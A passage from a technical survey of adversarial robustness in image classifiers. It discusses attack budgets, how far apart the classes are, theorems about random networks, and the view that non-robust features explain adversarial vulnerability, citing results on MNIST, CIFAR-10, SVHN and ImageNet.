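| 0.05 | 74.6 | 1.5/255 | 37.4 | 0.5/255 | 37.8 |
| 0.07 | 40.4 | 2/255 | 21.2 | 0.75/255 | 12.2 |
| 0.09 | 12.8 | 2.5/255 | 11.8 | 1/255 | 3.8 |
| 0.11 | 2.4 | 3/255 | 5.4 | 1.25/255 | 1.0 |

The MNIST network is far more robust in absolute terms than the CIFAR-10 network. A budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, is usual for colour images, and it lowers the MNIST network's accuracy by only about seven points from 98.7% on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network starts at 89.2% and loses almost all of its accuracy by 3/255.

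On Restricted ImageNet, changing each pixel value by at most one level out of 255 is enough to fool the network on nearly every image. Changes of at most half a level leave it with 37.8% accuracy. An ordinary 8-bit file can't store changes that small, and Goodfellow and colleagues thought a classifier should ignore them.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports that a naturally trained SVHN network's error rate rose from 5.13% to 94.14% at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. The remaining 5.86% accuracy is roughly half of what the CIFAR-10 network kept at a similar budget. At 8/255, Zhang and Wang's SVHN network still had 0.3% accuracy after 20 steps of PGD. SVHN may have a small group of unusually resistant images, although these results come from different networks under different attacks.

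Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, attacked a naturally trained CIFAR-100 network with 78.8% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 50% at a budget of 0.0014, about a third of one pixel level, and to 18.5% at 1/255. (The paper's text gives the latter budget as 8/255, but its table gives 1/255, and only 1/255 fits the table's other distances.) A CIFAR-10 network of similar design fell to 50% at 0.0027. Part of the gap between the two 50% budgets arises because the CIFAR-100 network had lower clean accuracy, so the attack had to fool only 37% of its correctly classified images to reach 50%, compared with 48% for the CIFAR-10 network.

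### Why the customary budgets give zero

On Croce and Hein's naturally trained networks, the smallest changes that FAB found averaged 0.066 on MNIST and 0.006 on CIFAR-10. These averages cover only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The usual budgets of 0.3 and 8/255 are about 4.5 and 5 times as large.

DeepFool, an older attack that stops as soon as it finds any error, gave averages of 0.078 and 0.008. A better attack than FAB might well lower the figures again.

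The curves explain a score of zero better than an average alone, because they show that few images lie far from any error. At a budget of 0.11, just over a third of the usual MNIST budget, only 24 of the 1,000 test digits were still classified correctly under PGD. The usual budgets are therefore well into the flat part of the curve, where natural networks have similar accuracy however much they differ at smaller budgets.

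Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained two MNIST networks naturally and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at 0.1. The smaller one, with two convolutional layers, had 99.20% clean accuracy and kept 59.8% under attack. The larger one, with four, had 99.51% and kept 86.0%. The network in the table above, whose clean accuracy is within a percentage point of both, must score between 2.4% and 12.8% at the same budget. It was attacked with more steps and restarts, but that probably explains only a little of the gap, since a stronger attack usually lowered Yang and colleagues' figures by just one to five points. At 0.3, Wang and Yu's naturally trained MNIST network had no accuracy left.

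Network design also matters at small budgets. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) reports attacks on 6,466 designs, all naturally trained on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe. At a budget of 1/255, the best design kept 54.0% accuracy under Auto-PGD, while designs that search algorithms had picked for high clean accuracy kept about 18%.

The 54.0% is the highest accuracy any design reached under that attack, and that design may classify clean images poorly, so the figure doesn't show that robustness can be tripled without lowering clean accuracy. When Jung and colleagues instead had the algorithms pick designs by their accuracy under FGSM, clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, to just under 94%, and accuracy under Auto-PGD rose only to between 21% and 23%.

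### How far apart are the classes?

Errors may lie so close to the images because the classes are close to each other. If some images of cats and dogs had nearly identical pixel values, any boundary between them would have to pass close to both, whatever the training method.

Suppose two images of different classes are an L-infinity distance D apart. If D is at most 2ε, the image halfway between them lies in the balls of radius ε around both, and no classifier can give it both labels. If D is more than 2ε, the balls don't overlap, so the two labels don't conflict.

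Yang and colleagues ran an exact search for the nearest training image of a different class to each training image and each test image. The table gives the smallest distance for each of the two sets. The last column is half the smallest training distance, which is the budget at which the first conflict appears.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Training to training | Test to training | First conflict |
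|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

Yang and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 for MNIST, but the digits are far enough apart for 0.3 as well. They removed three of SVHN's 73,257 images: two copies of one picture, labelled 1 and 5, and a noisy, mislabelled one. They also removed three duplicated pictures with conflicting labels and two very noisy ones from Restricted ImageNet. They didn't measure CIFAR-100, whose more similar classes might be closer together.

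The classes are far enough apart that the boundary could be much farther from the images than natural training puts it. On CIFAR-10, even the closest pair of training images from different classes leaves room for a boundary 0.106 from each. The naturally trained network starts making errors at an average distance of 0.006, about 18 times closer. On MNIST, the ratio is between five and six. These distances don't explain why the boundary ends up so close, but one popular explanation is the large number of pixels.

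### A classifier that is both accurate and robust

Yang and colleagues also prove that separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Their classifier gives each image the label of the class with the nearest member. Suppose all classes are at least 2r apart, and an attacker moves an image x by less than r. The altered image is less than r from x, which is in its original class, and more than r from every member of the other classes, since those are at least 2r from x. Its original class is therefore still the nearest, so its label doesn't change.

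This weakens an earlier argument that accuracy and robustness must conflict. That argument used an artificial dataset with overlapping classes, and it holds only when the attack budget is at least the distance between the classes' average values. Real image datasets don't meet those conditions at the usual budgets. Yang and colleagues also cite two groups who used a different method to calculate the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack on standard datasets, and found that it was zero at typical budgets.

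Ordinary networks can represent such a classifier too. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on attacked images from both the training and test sets, the CIFAR-10 network reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% under PGD at 0.031. The SVHN network reached 100.00% and 99.90%. A standard wide residual network therefore has enough capacity to classify images correctly throughout nearly all of those balls, at least as far as PGD can detect. Because the networks trained on the test set, these results don't measure accuracy on unseen images.

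### Existing is not the same as learnable

When trained without the test set, a CIFAR-10 network using the same method reached 83.87% accuracy on clean images and 41.75% under PGD. The 58 points separating the PGD result from 100% are mostly a failure to generalise from the training images to new ones. Separation between the classes doesn't help with that, because the nearest-class construction requires every image that belongs to each class, including future ones.

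The separation result is also weaker than it looks, because L-infinity distance is the largest difference at any single pixel value, and two unrelated photographs almost always differ a lot somewhere, whatever they show. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels at random and measured again, the smallest distance between differently labelled images on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which they take as a sign that the real classes are better separated than random groups. But the average distance to the nearest image with a different label fell only from 0.479 to 0.476, so the nearest picture of another class is typically hardly further away than the nearest picture of any kind. The classes are separate mainly because the photographs are all far apart, and L-infinity closeness is a poor guide to what a new photograph shows.

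Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that a problem can have a perfect robust classifier and still make it practically impossible to learn one. With 50,000 examples, as many as CIFAR-10 has for training, their construction works like this:

- Each example has 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, which allows about 4.2 million combinations.
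- An arbitrary rule assigns one of two labels to every combination.
- The last feature is tiny, and its sign always matches the label.

A learner that uses only the tiny feature classifies every clean example correctly. An attacker can erase that feature with an equally tiny change, so a robust classifier has to apply the arbitrary rule. Such a classifier exists, but 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations and give no information about the labels of the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, no learning method can exceed 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

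The theorem limits what we can conclude from the separation between classes, but it doesn't estimate how hard CIFAR-10 is, because photographs don't follow an arbitrary rule. Prach and Lampert report a milder version of the effect on real data, where more training images reliably improved robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Most of their experiments limit the Euclidean size of the change.

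They also prove that 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples are always enough for 99% robust accuracy at a budget of δ/2, provided that some classifier is robust at δ. For CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.106 and d = 3,072, the bound is 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images, which is too large to be useful in training a network.

Even among linear classifiers, a robust one can be harder to learn than an accurate one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers two classes with a gap between them. Any line through the gap classifies perfectly, and standard methods find one easily. If the attacker's budget is as large as the gap allows, only one line resists the attack. Finding it takes examples from the very edges of both classes, and the number of examples needed grows with the number of dimensions.

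### Are the customary budgets the right ones?

The separation measurements give one good reason to keep the usual budgets, since they suggest that robustness at those budgets is possible. Sharing the same budgets also makes defences easier to compare. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) collected defences for CIFAR-10, and two of the best known were both built for 8/255, so their scores are directly comparable. Naturally trained networks score close to zero at these budgets, so a high score can't be an accident of design, as it might be at 1/255.

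But the budgets are conventions, and they aren't equally demanding. The MNIST budget is 81% of the smallest change to each image that could make two training images from different classes identical. The share is 67% for SVHN, 30% for CIFAR-10 and only 6% for Restricted ImageNet. Researchers don't agree on a budget for the full ImageNet. Dong and colleagues list three defences built for 16/255, while Shafahi and colleagues tested at 2/255.

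Larger budgets soon stop being a fair test, because an attacker can turn two images from different classes into the same image, and no classifier can label both correctly. On CIFAR-10, this becomes possible for the first images at a budget of 0.106 and for a typical image at about 0.24. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image grey.

A more serious objection is that the choice of budget can decide which network looks better. Finlay and colleagues compared two hardened CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on FGSM images and the other trained with a penalty on large loss gradients. The penalised network looked clearly more robust at first, because its accuracy fell to 50% at a budget of 0.0090, compared with 0.0056 for the FGSM-trained network. At 8/255 the order reversed, and the FGSM-trained network kept 7.3% accuracy while the penalised one kept 1.7%. Dong and colleagues found such reversals among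 published defences too, and recommend plotting accuracy over the whole range of budgets.

Finlay and colleagues prefer to report the 50% point, which they think describes a network better than its accuracy at one chosen budget. For natural networks, it is more informative than an accuracy of zero. But it is still a single number, and in their own comparison, reporting it alone would have hidden the FGSM-trained network's advantage at 8/255.

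A fixed budget also gives researchers a target to train for. Croce and Hein found that under PGD, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network fell from 87.6% at its training budget of 0.3 to 64.7% at 0.325 and 13.8% at 0.35. The digits are still far enough apart at 0.35 for a perfect classifier to exist, so overlap between the classes didn't cause the drop. The network had learned to withstand changes only up to about the size it was trained on, which a test at 0.3 alone would not have shown.

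## Does the large number of pixels explain the weakness?

A naturally trained network's decision boundaries lie much closer to the images than the distance between the classes requires. An early explanation, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that an image has so many pixel values that a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the network's output.

### How small changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

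s(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ + b

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Suppose an image has a positive score and the classifier is right. FGSM is the best possible attack on a linear classifier, and it lowers the score by

ε Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Apart from the limits on valid pixel values, the L-infinity distance from the image to the boundary is therefore

s(x) / Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The absolute weights add up to 30.72, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower the score by 0.96. If each pixel value instead moves by 8/255 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel. A sum of n random signs has a typical size of √n, so the score changes by about 0.017. The attacker's change therefore has √3,072, or about 55, times the effect of a typical random one. For MNIST's 784 inputs,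 the ratio is 28.

An image with a score of 0.2 would be 0.0065 from the boundary, about a fifth of the budget. Yet random changes at the full budget would almost never make the classifier mislabel it. This is why a network can tolerate heavy noise and still fail under attack.

Equal weights give the largest possible ratio. For 3,072 inputs, the ratio drops to about 44 if the weights follow a bell curve, and to 1 if only one weight is non-zero.

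Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier researchers had suspected extreme non-linearity. Designers favour units such as ReLU because nearly linear networks are easier to train, but the same near-linearity lets small changes to many pixels add up. As evidence, they pointed to the success of FGSM, which relies on a linear approximation, and to the weakness of linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers. One such classifier got 99.9% of MNIST digits wrong when attacked at a budget of 0.25.

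They also trained networks on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel. FGSM still fooled these networks on 86% to 90% of the digits, about as often as it fooled a network trained without noise. That fits the arithmetic, since random noise hardly moves the score and training on it therefore changes the network little.

### Many pixels are not enough

A linear classifier with many inputs can also be very robust. For example, a classifier could label an image "light" if its average pixel value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. To change the label of a pure white image, an attacker has to lower the average from 1 to 0.5, and a budget of ε lowers it by at most ε. The distance to the boundary is therefore 0.5 whether the image has one pixel or a million. A chosen change is still √n times as effective as a random one, but the evidence for the right class adds up across the pixels just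 as the effect of the attack does.

The attack gains from extra pixels only if the evidence adds up more slowly. With random weights, it does. The contributions of the pixels to the score then mostly cancel, so the score grows like √n while the attacker's total grows like n. If pixel values typically differ from their average by σ, the distance to the boundary is roughly

σ / √n

For CIFAR-10, with σ near 0.25, the estimate is 0.0045. The smallest changes that Croce and Hein found on their naturally trained network averaged 0.006, surprisingly close to such a crude estimate. For MNIST, with σ near 0.31, the estimate is 0.011, but the smallest changes they found on their network averaged 0.066, six times as large.

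The number of pixels can't explain why the MNIST network was so much more robust. CIFAR-10 images have four times as many input values as MNIST images, which should halve the distance, but the measured distances differ by a factor of 11.

### Why the gradient grows with image size

Deep networks start training from random weights, so the estimate for random weights is relevant to them too. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) calculates the size of the loss gradient at the start of training, measured by its L1 norm. This norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and it determines how much a small attack can raise the loss.

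Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that the attacker's effect would grow in proportion to the number of inputs d, on the assumption that the average weight stays the same size. But the usual random initialisation makes the weights smaller when a unit has more inputs. It sets their variance in proportion to 1/d so that signals neither explode nor die out as they pass through the layers. A typical weight then has size 1/√d, and d of them add up to

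d × 1/√d = √d

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds for deep networks. The gradient of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the logit, and each path contributes the product of its weights. A wider hidden layer adds paths but shrinks the weights that leave it, and the two effects cancel exactly in the average squared gradient. That average is 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, so a typical entry is 1/√d for any depth and hidden widths.

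The proof covers fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. It assumes that the weights are independent between layers and that each ReLU switches off half the time, regardless of the weights. It doesn't cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections carry signals past some layers. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks in the earlier tables are residual. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the principle to extend to residual networks too.

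A large gradient also doesn't prove that the decision boundary is close, since rescaling the logits changes the gradient without changing any prediction. The distance depends on the logit margin divided by the L1 norm of the margin's gradient, and training changes both.

### Enlarging an image without adding content

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the growth persists after training. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, so the largest images show the same content with 64 times as many input values. They then trained a convolutional network for each size, keeping the number of weights the same and the structure nearly the same.

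Clean accuracy was the same at all image sizes. The L1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √d, as predicted, so it was about eight times as large for the biggest images as for the smallest. The networks for larger images were also easier to fool. The attack used a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of the usual 8/255. At 8/255, even the network for the smallest images would probably have had near-zero accuracy, which would have hidden any effect of size.

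So higher dimension does make naturally trained networks more fragile, but the enlarged images also show that this fragility is avoidable. The classifier for small images could be used on enlarged ones by first averaging each block of copied pixels. Changing every pixel in a block by at most ε changes the block's average by at most ε, so the extra pixels would not help an attacker. An equally robust classifier therefore exists at every image size, but natural training doesn't produce it.

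Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained networks on PGD images. As they strengthened the attack used in training, the effect of image size shrank and eventually disappeared. The networks then had the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every size, as if they had first reduced the images to 32 pixels per side.

Real high-resolution photographs contain extra detail, which could help a classifier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, at 256 pixels per side, with shrunken copies. Naturally trained networks were again more vulnerable at higher resolutions, but with PGD training, the full-size photographs gave a clearly better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than the shrunken ones. More pixels can therefore make robustness easier to achieve if the network is trained to use them well.

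### Theorems about random networks

Several proofs go beyond the size of the gradient and show that adversarial examples exist in networks with random weights. They treat a network with one output, whose sign decides between two classes, and they measure changes by Euclidean length. Write ‖x‖ for the length of an image x. The usual result is that a change of length about

‖x‖ / √d

is enough to flip the sign. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is ‖x‖/55, or 1.8% of the image's length, apart from constant factors.

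For a linear classifier with d inputs, a random weight vector w is nearly at right angles to any given image x when d is large, so the score is only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Moving the image a distance of about ‖x‖/√d along w therefore cancels the score. The same argument applies to a network if its gradient stays nearly constant over that distance.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) showed that in certain random networks the gradient keeps at least a minimum length throughout a small ball around the image, so an attacker who keeps following it will flip the output before leaving the ball. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that the gradient of a two-layer network hardly changes over such distances, so one step is enough. *Adversarial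 Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended this to more layers.

Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that adversarial examples exist for them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) tightened the bound on the distance to these examples and showed how to find them. In the table, "channels" are the values stored at each position, such as red, green and blue, and "constant depth" means the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows.

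| Source | Random network | Main conditions | Size of the change | Do gradient steps find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fully connected, ReLU | constant depth; each layer much narrower than the one before | ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors | yes, with many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, ReLU or smooth units | width not exponential in d; for ReLU, also larger than d | ‖x‖/√d | yes, in one step |
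| Bartlett and colleagues | fully connected, ReLU | constant depth; no layer exponentially wider than another | ‖x‖/√d, times a factor that grows with depth | yes, in one step |
| Daniely | convolutional, ReLU | constant depth; enough channels | at most ‖x‖/√c for c input channels, up to logarithmic factors | the proof gives no method |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth units but not ReLU | constant depth; channel counts that grow little between layers | ‖x‖/√d | yes, in one step |

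Daniely and Mehalel credit Montanari and Wu with removing the condition on width for fully connected networks altogether.

These proofs assume nothing about how the images are distributed. They apply even to tasks for which some other classifier would be perfectly robust, so the weakness they prove comes from the network. Daniely and Schacham think such tasks are the interesting ones, since people classify pictures without being fooled in this way.

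### How far the theorems reach

All five results are for networks with random weights. Such a network hasn't learned anything, so an "adversarial example" for it is only an input that changes an arbitrary answer. The proofs rely on the weights being independent of the image. Training makes the weights depend on the training images and usually pushes those images away from the decision boundary, so the proofs don't apply to trained networks.

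Experiments on random networks agree well with the theory. Bubeck and colleagues tested random networks with one hidden layer on 10,000 random inputs. Once the input dimension and the width were both above 50, a single gradient step could flip the output for every input. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but had to be larger.

In a small experiment on MNIST, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones. They rescaled the images to a length of 28 so that ‖x‖/√d, the basic scale for random weights, was exactly 1. When they tested 1,000 digits, gradient descent usually found an adversarial example a few units away. Training had therefore moved the boundary several times farther away than the basic scale, but still only to about a tenth of the image's length.

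Trained networks also differ from random ones in their response to a single step. The one-step theorems describe random networks that are almost linear at the relevant distance, while the loss of a naturally trained network often curves too much for FGSM's linear approximation to hold at 8/255. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

Some of the conditions also rule out ordinary classifiers. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires every layer, including the input, to have at least

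(C ℓ log D)²⁴⁰ˡ

units, apart from a small factor, where l (also written ℓ) is the number of hidden layers, D is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. Even with one hidden layer and C equal to 1, an image of 3,072 values falls short by more than 200 orders of magnitude. The experiments on random networks suggest that this condition is an artefact of the proof, but the theorem itself guarantees nothing at realistic sizes.

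Daniely's bound depends on the number of input channels instead of the number of pixels, so it is weak for colour photographs, which have only three channels. The version for units with odd symmetry doesn't guarantee an adversarial example for a four-channel image, even within 1.5 times the image's norm. Daniely and Mehalel fix the dependence on channels, but their result requires that the number of channels not grow much between layers, and image classifiers usually expand three colour channels into dozens in the first layer.

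Bartlett and colleagues also prove that if the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples because its output barely changes. Such a network is useless as a classifier, but it shows that a high input dimension doesn't by itself make a network sensitive.

### Must every classifier be vulnerable?

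Another argument is that the weakness comes from the data. It starts from concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional space that puts nearly all points close to the edge of any large region.

Suppose each of a point's d coordinates is drawn from a standard bell curve, and the space is split into two classes of equal probability. More than 95% of the points in each class are then within a distance of 2 of the other class. This holds for every such split, so no choice of classifier can avoid it. A typical point has length √d, which is 100 for 10,000 coordinates, so changing a point by 2% of its length is nearly always enough to change its class.

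*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer and colleagues) and *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues) used arguments of this kind to link vulnerability to dimension. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that such proofs require data spread evenly over the input dimensions, such as points on concentric spheres or data with a bounded density that covers the whole space. Photographs aren't spread out like that. Nearly every possible grid of pixel values looks like static, and neighbouring pixels become more alike as the resolution rises.

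Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use a more realistic assumption. They suppose that a generator g turns a list of k random numbers z into an image g(z). The k numbers, called latent variables, might control such things as the lighting or the shape of an object. If a change of length 1 in z changes the image by at most L, and no class has more than half the probability, then for any classifier

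share of images with an adversarial example within η ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp( −(η/L)²/2 )

At η = 2L, the share is at least 83%. If the images are scaled so that their typical length is about √k, and L is 1, the guaranteed change is about 20% of an image's length when k is 100, which is large enough to see. When k is 10,000, it is 2%.

The relevant dimension is k, the number of latent variables. Copying each pixel 64 times doesn't change k, so this theorem can't explain why the networks for enlarged CIFAR-10 images became more vulnerable.

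The theorem also predicts that more classes make robustness slightly harder to achieve. Its limit on the average distance falls by about 15% when the number of classes rises from ten to 100. That is too little to explain large differences between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though the robustness of real networks may depend more strongly on the number of classes than the limit does.

### Comparing the limit with real networks

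Fawzi and colleagues estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 with an image generator that has 100 latent variables. The table gives the size of change enough to fool a network on a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the average image length. In the "generated" column, the changed image must also be one the generator can produce, while in the "any" column all changes are allowed.

| Network | Clean error | Generated | Any |
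|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for every classifier | – | 10% | 10% |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The ordinary Wide ResNet fails at changes 500 times smaller than the limit. On SVHN, the limit is 36% and the most robust of three networks fails at 1.4%. The theorem proves that no classifier can be perfectly robust if the generator describes the data well. But it allows far more robustness than naturally trained networks have, so it can't explain why their accuracy falls to zero at the usual budgets.

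A second result by Fawzi and colleagues shows how much of the weakness is avoidable. Any classifier can be modified to first replace its input with the nearest image that the generator can produce. The modified classifier gives the same answers on generated images, and fooling it takes a change at least half as large as the change needed to fool the original when the attacker can use only generated images. For the Wide ResNet, this would raise the figure in the last column from 0.020% to at least 0.29%, about 15 times as much. The improvement doesn't require fewer pixels, though finding the nearest generated image may be slow, and real photographs may not match any generated image exactly.

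The theorem's assumption of a smooth generator may also fail for natural images. If it held for natural images with a very large number of latent variables, tiny changes would fool people as well, since the theorem covers every classifier. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional.

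### The same number of pixels, different robustness

The number of pixels doesn't fully explain the weakness, because networks with the same input size can differ greatly in how fragile they are. Zhang and Wang's natural and PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks had the same design and input size, yet only the PGD-trained one kept any accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Jung and colleagues' naturally trained designs also differed widely at 1/255.

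Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks of one design with different methods, including PGD training and direct penalties on the gradient, then attacked them by changing each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range. Whatever the training method, the average size of the loss gradient predicted almost exactly how vulnerable each network was. With changes this small, the attack does work by adding up many small effects. But the sizes of those effects varied widely between networks with the same number of input pixels.

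Network design also affects the size of the gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that layers which average neighbouring values reduce the gradient at initialisation, and that the gradient should not depend on image size at all if the network shrinks the image only by averaging. On CIFAR-10, they trained 20 networks that shrank the image by averaging and 20 that did so by skipping positions. The averaging networks were harder to fool, at nearly the same clean accuracy, but their advantage was smaller than the theory predicted because training had made their gradients about ten times as large as at initialisation.

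The large number of pixels explains why a chosen change can succeed where random noise of the same size fails, and why that change can be so small. The size needed to fool a particular network depends on how its weights combine the pixels, and natural training can increase the gradients of a network designed to start with small ones.

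## Does the network rely on patterns that people do not see?

Natural training can make a network's gradients much larger, possibly because sensitivity to faint pixel patterns improves accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary image collections contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label well, even on new images, and that tiny changes can reverse these patterns. A network trained only for accuracy learns to use them along with other predictive patterns. On this view, the attacker succeeds by replacing one class's faint patterns with another's.

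### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Below, E[…] is the average over images and their labels, and δ is any change within the attacker's budget.

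- A feature is useful if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some positive ρ. Its value then tends to agree with the label.
- A feature is robustly useful if E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some positive γ. It then still tends to agree with the label after the attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the second condition fails for every γ ≥ 0. The attacker can then make it point to the wrong class on average.

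A feature can be robust at one perturbation budget and non-robust at a larger one. The natural training loss does not include the perturbation δ, so it depends only on how useful a feature is.

### One strong feature and 3,072 weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial dataset that shows how this can go wrong under L-infinity attacks. Each example has one strong feature and many weak ones. With as many weak features as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values, it might look like this:

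x₁ = y with probability 0.95, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x₃₀₇₃ each follow a bell curve with mean 0.05y and variance 1

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time. The average of all 3,072 has the same mean, 0.05y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. The mean is therefore about 2.8 standard deviations from zero, and the average's sign matches the label on about 99.7% of examples.

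Suppose the attacker can change every number by up to 0.1. Shifting each weak feature by 0.1 against the label moves its mean from 0.05y to −0.05y, so their average has the right sign on only about 0.3% of examples. This shift is a tenth of a weak feature's normal spread. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.9, or from −1 to −0.9, so its sign stays the same.

| Features used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
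|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| All features, weighted for the best clean accuracy | 99.9% | 1% |

The classifier in the last row takes the sign of

2.94x₁ + 0.1(x₂ + … + x₃₀₇₃)

These weights match the evidence that each feature provides, and with enough examples, minimising the cross-entropy loss produces exactly this classifier. The weak features together contribute 15.4 on average, about five times as much as the strong one, so they usually determine the prediction when the two disagree. Natural training produces this classifier because relying on the strong feature alone would misclassify 5% of clean examples instead of 0.1%.

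No other classifier can do well on both clean and robust accuracy. If an attacker reverses the weak features of a positive example whose strong feature is correct, the result looks exactly like a clean negative example whose strong feature is wrong. Any classifier must treat the two alike, and correct strong features are 19 times as common as wrong ones. Tsipras and colleagues prove that robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

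Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on real images, but natural training can favour fragile features even when this is possible. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-dimensional dataset on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, yet training with any standard loss produces an accurate but fragile one.

Tsipras and colleagues also tested their account with linear classifiers on MNIST. Natural training gave weight even to features only weakly correlated with the label. When they trained naturally on only the more strongly correlated features, the classifier became robust. Adding weaker features raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

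### Removing the non-robust features

Real images don't come with a list of their features, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. Their first CIFAR-10 experiment tested whether natural training gives a robust network when the training images contain mainly robust features:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
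3. Adjust the starting image's pixels in 1,000 gradient steps, so that the network's last hidden layer responds to it much as it responds to x.
4. Give the result the label of x, and train a new network naturally on all the results.

The rebuilt images contain the features that the robust network uses. The rest of their content comes mostly from the starting image, which is unrelated to the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the images using a naturally trained network. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks trained naturally on each set.

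| Training images | Clean | Euclidean budget 0.25 | Euclidean budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Rebuilt with the natural network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Attacks of up to 2,500 steps with several step sizes left accuracy at about 48% at the smaller budget. Natural training can therefore produce some robustness when the fragile patterns no longer predict the label. The original, adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 70.90% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, so much of its robustness didn't carry over to the naturally trained network.

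### Training on images that look mislabelled

The second experiment tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues used PGD on a naturally trained network to push each training image towards a chosen wrong class, again with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. They labelled each altered image with that wrong class, trained a new network on these images, and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

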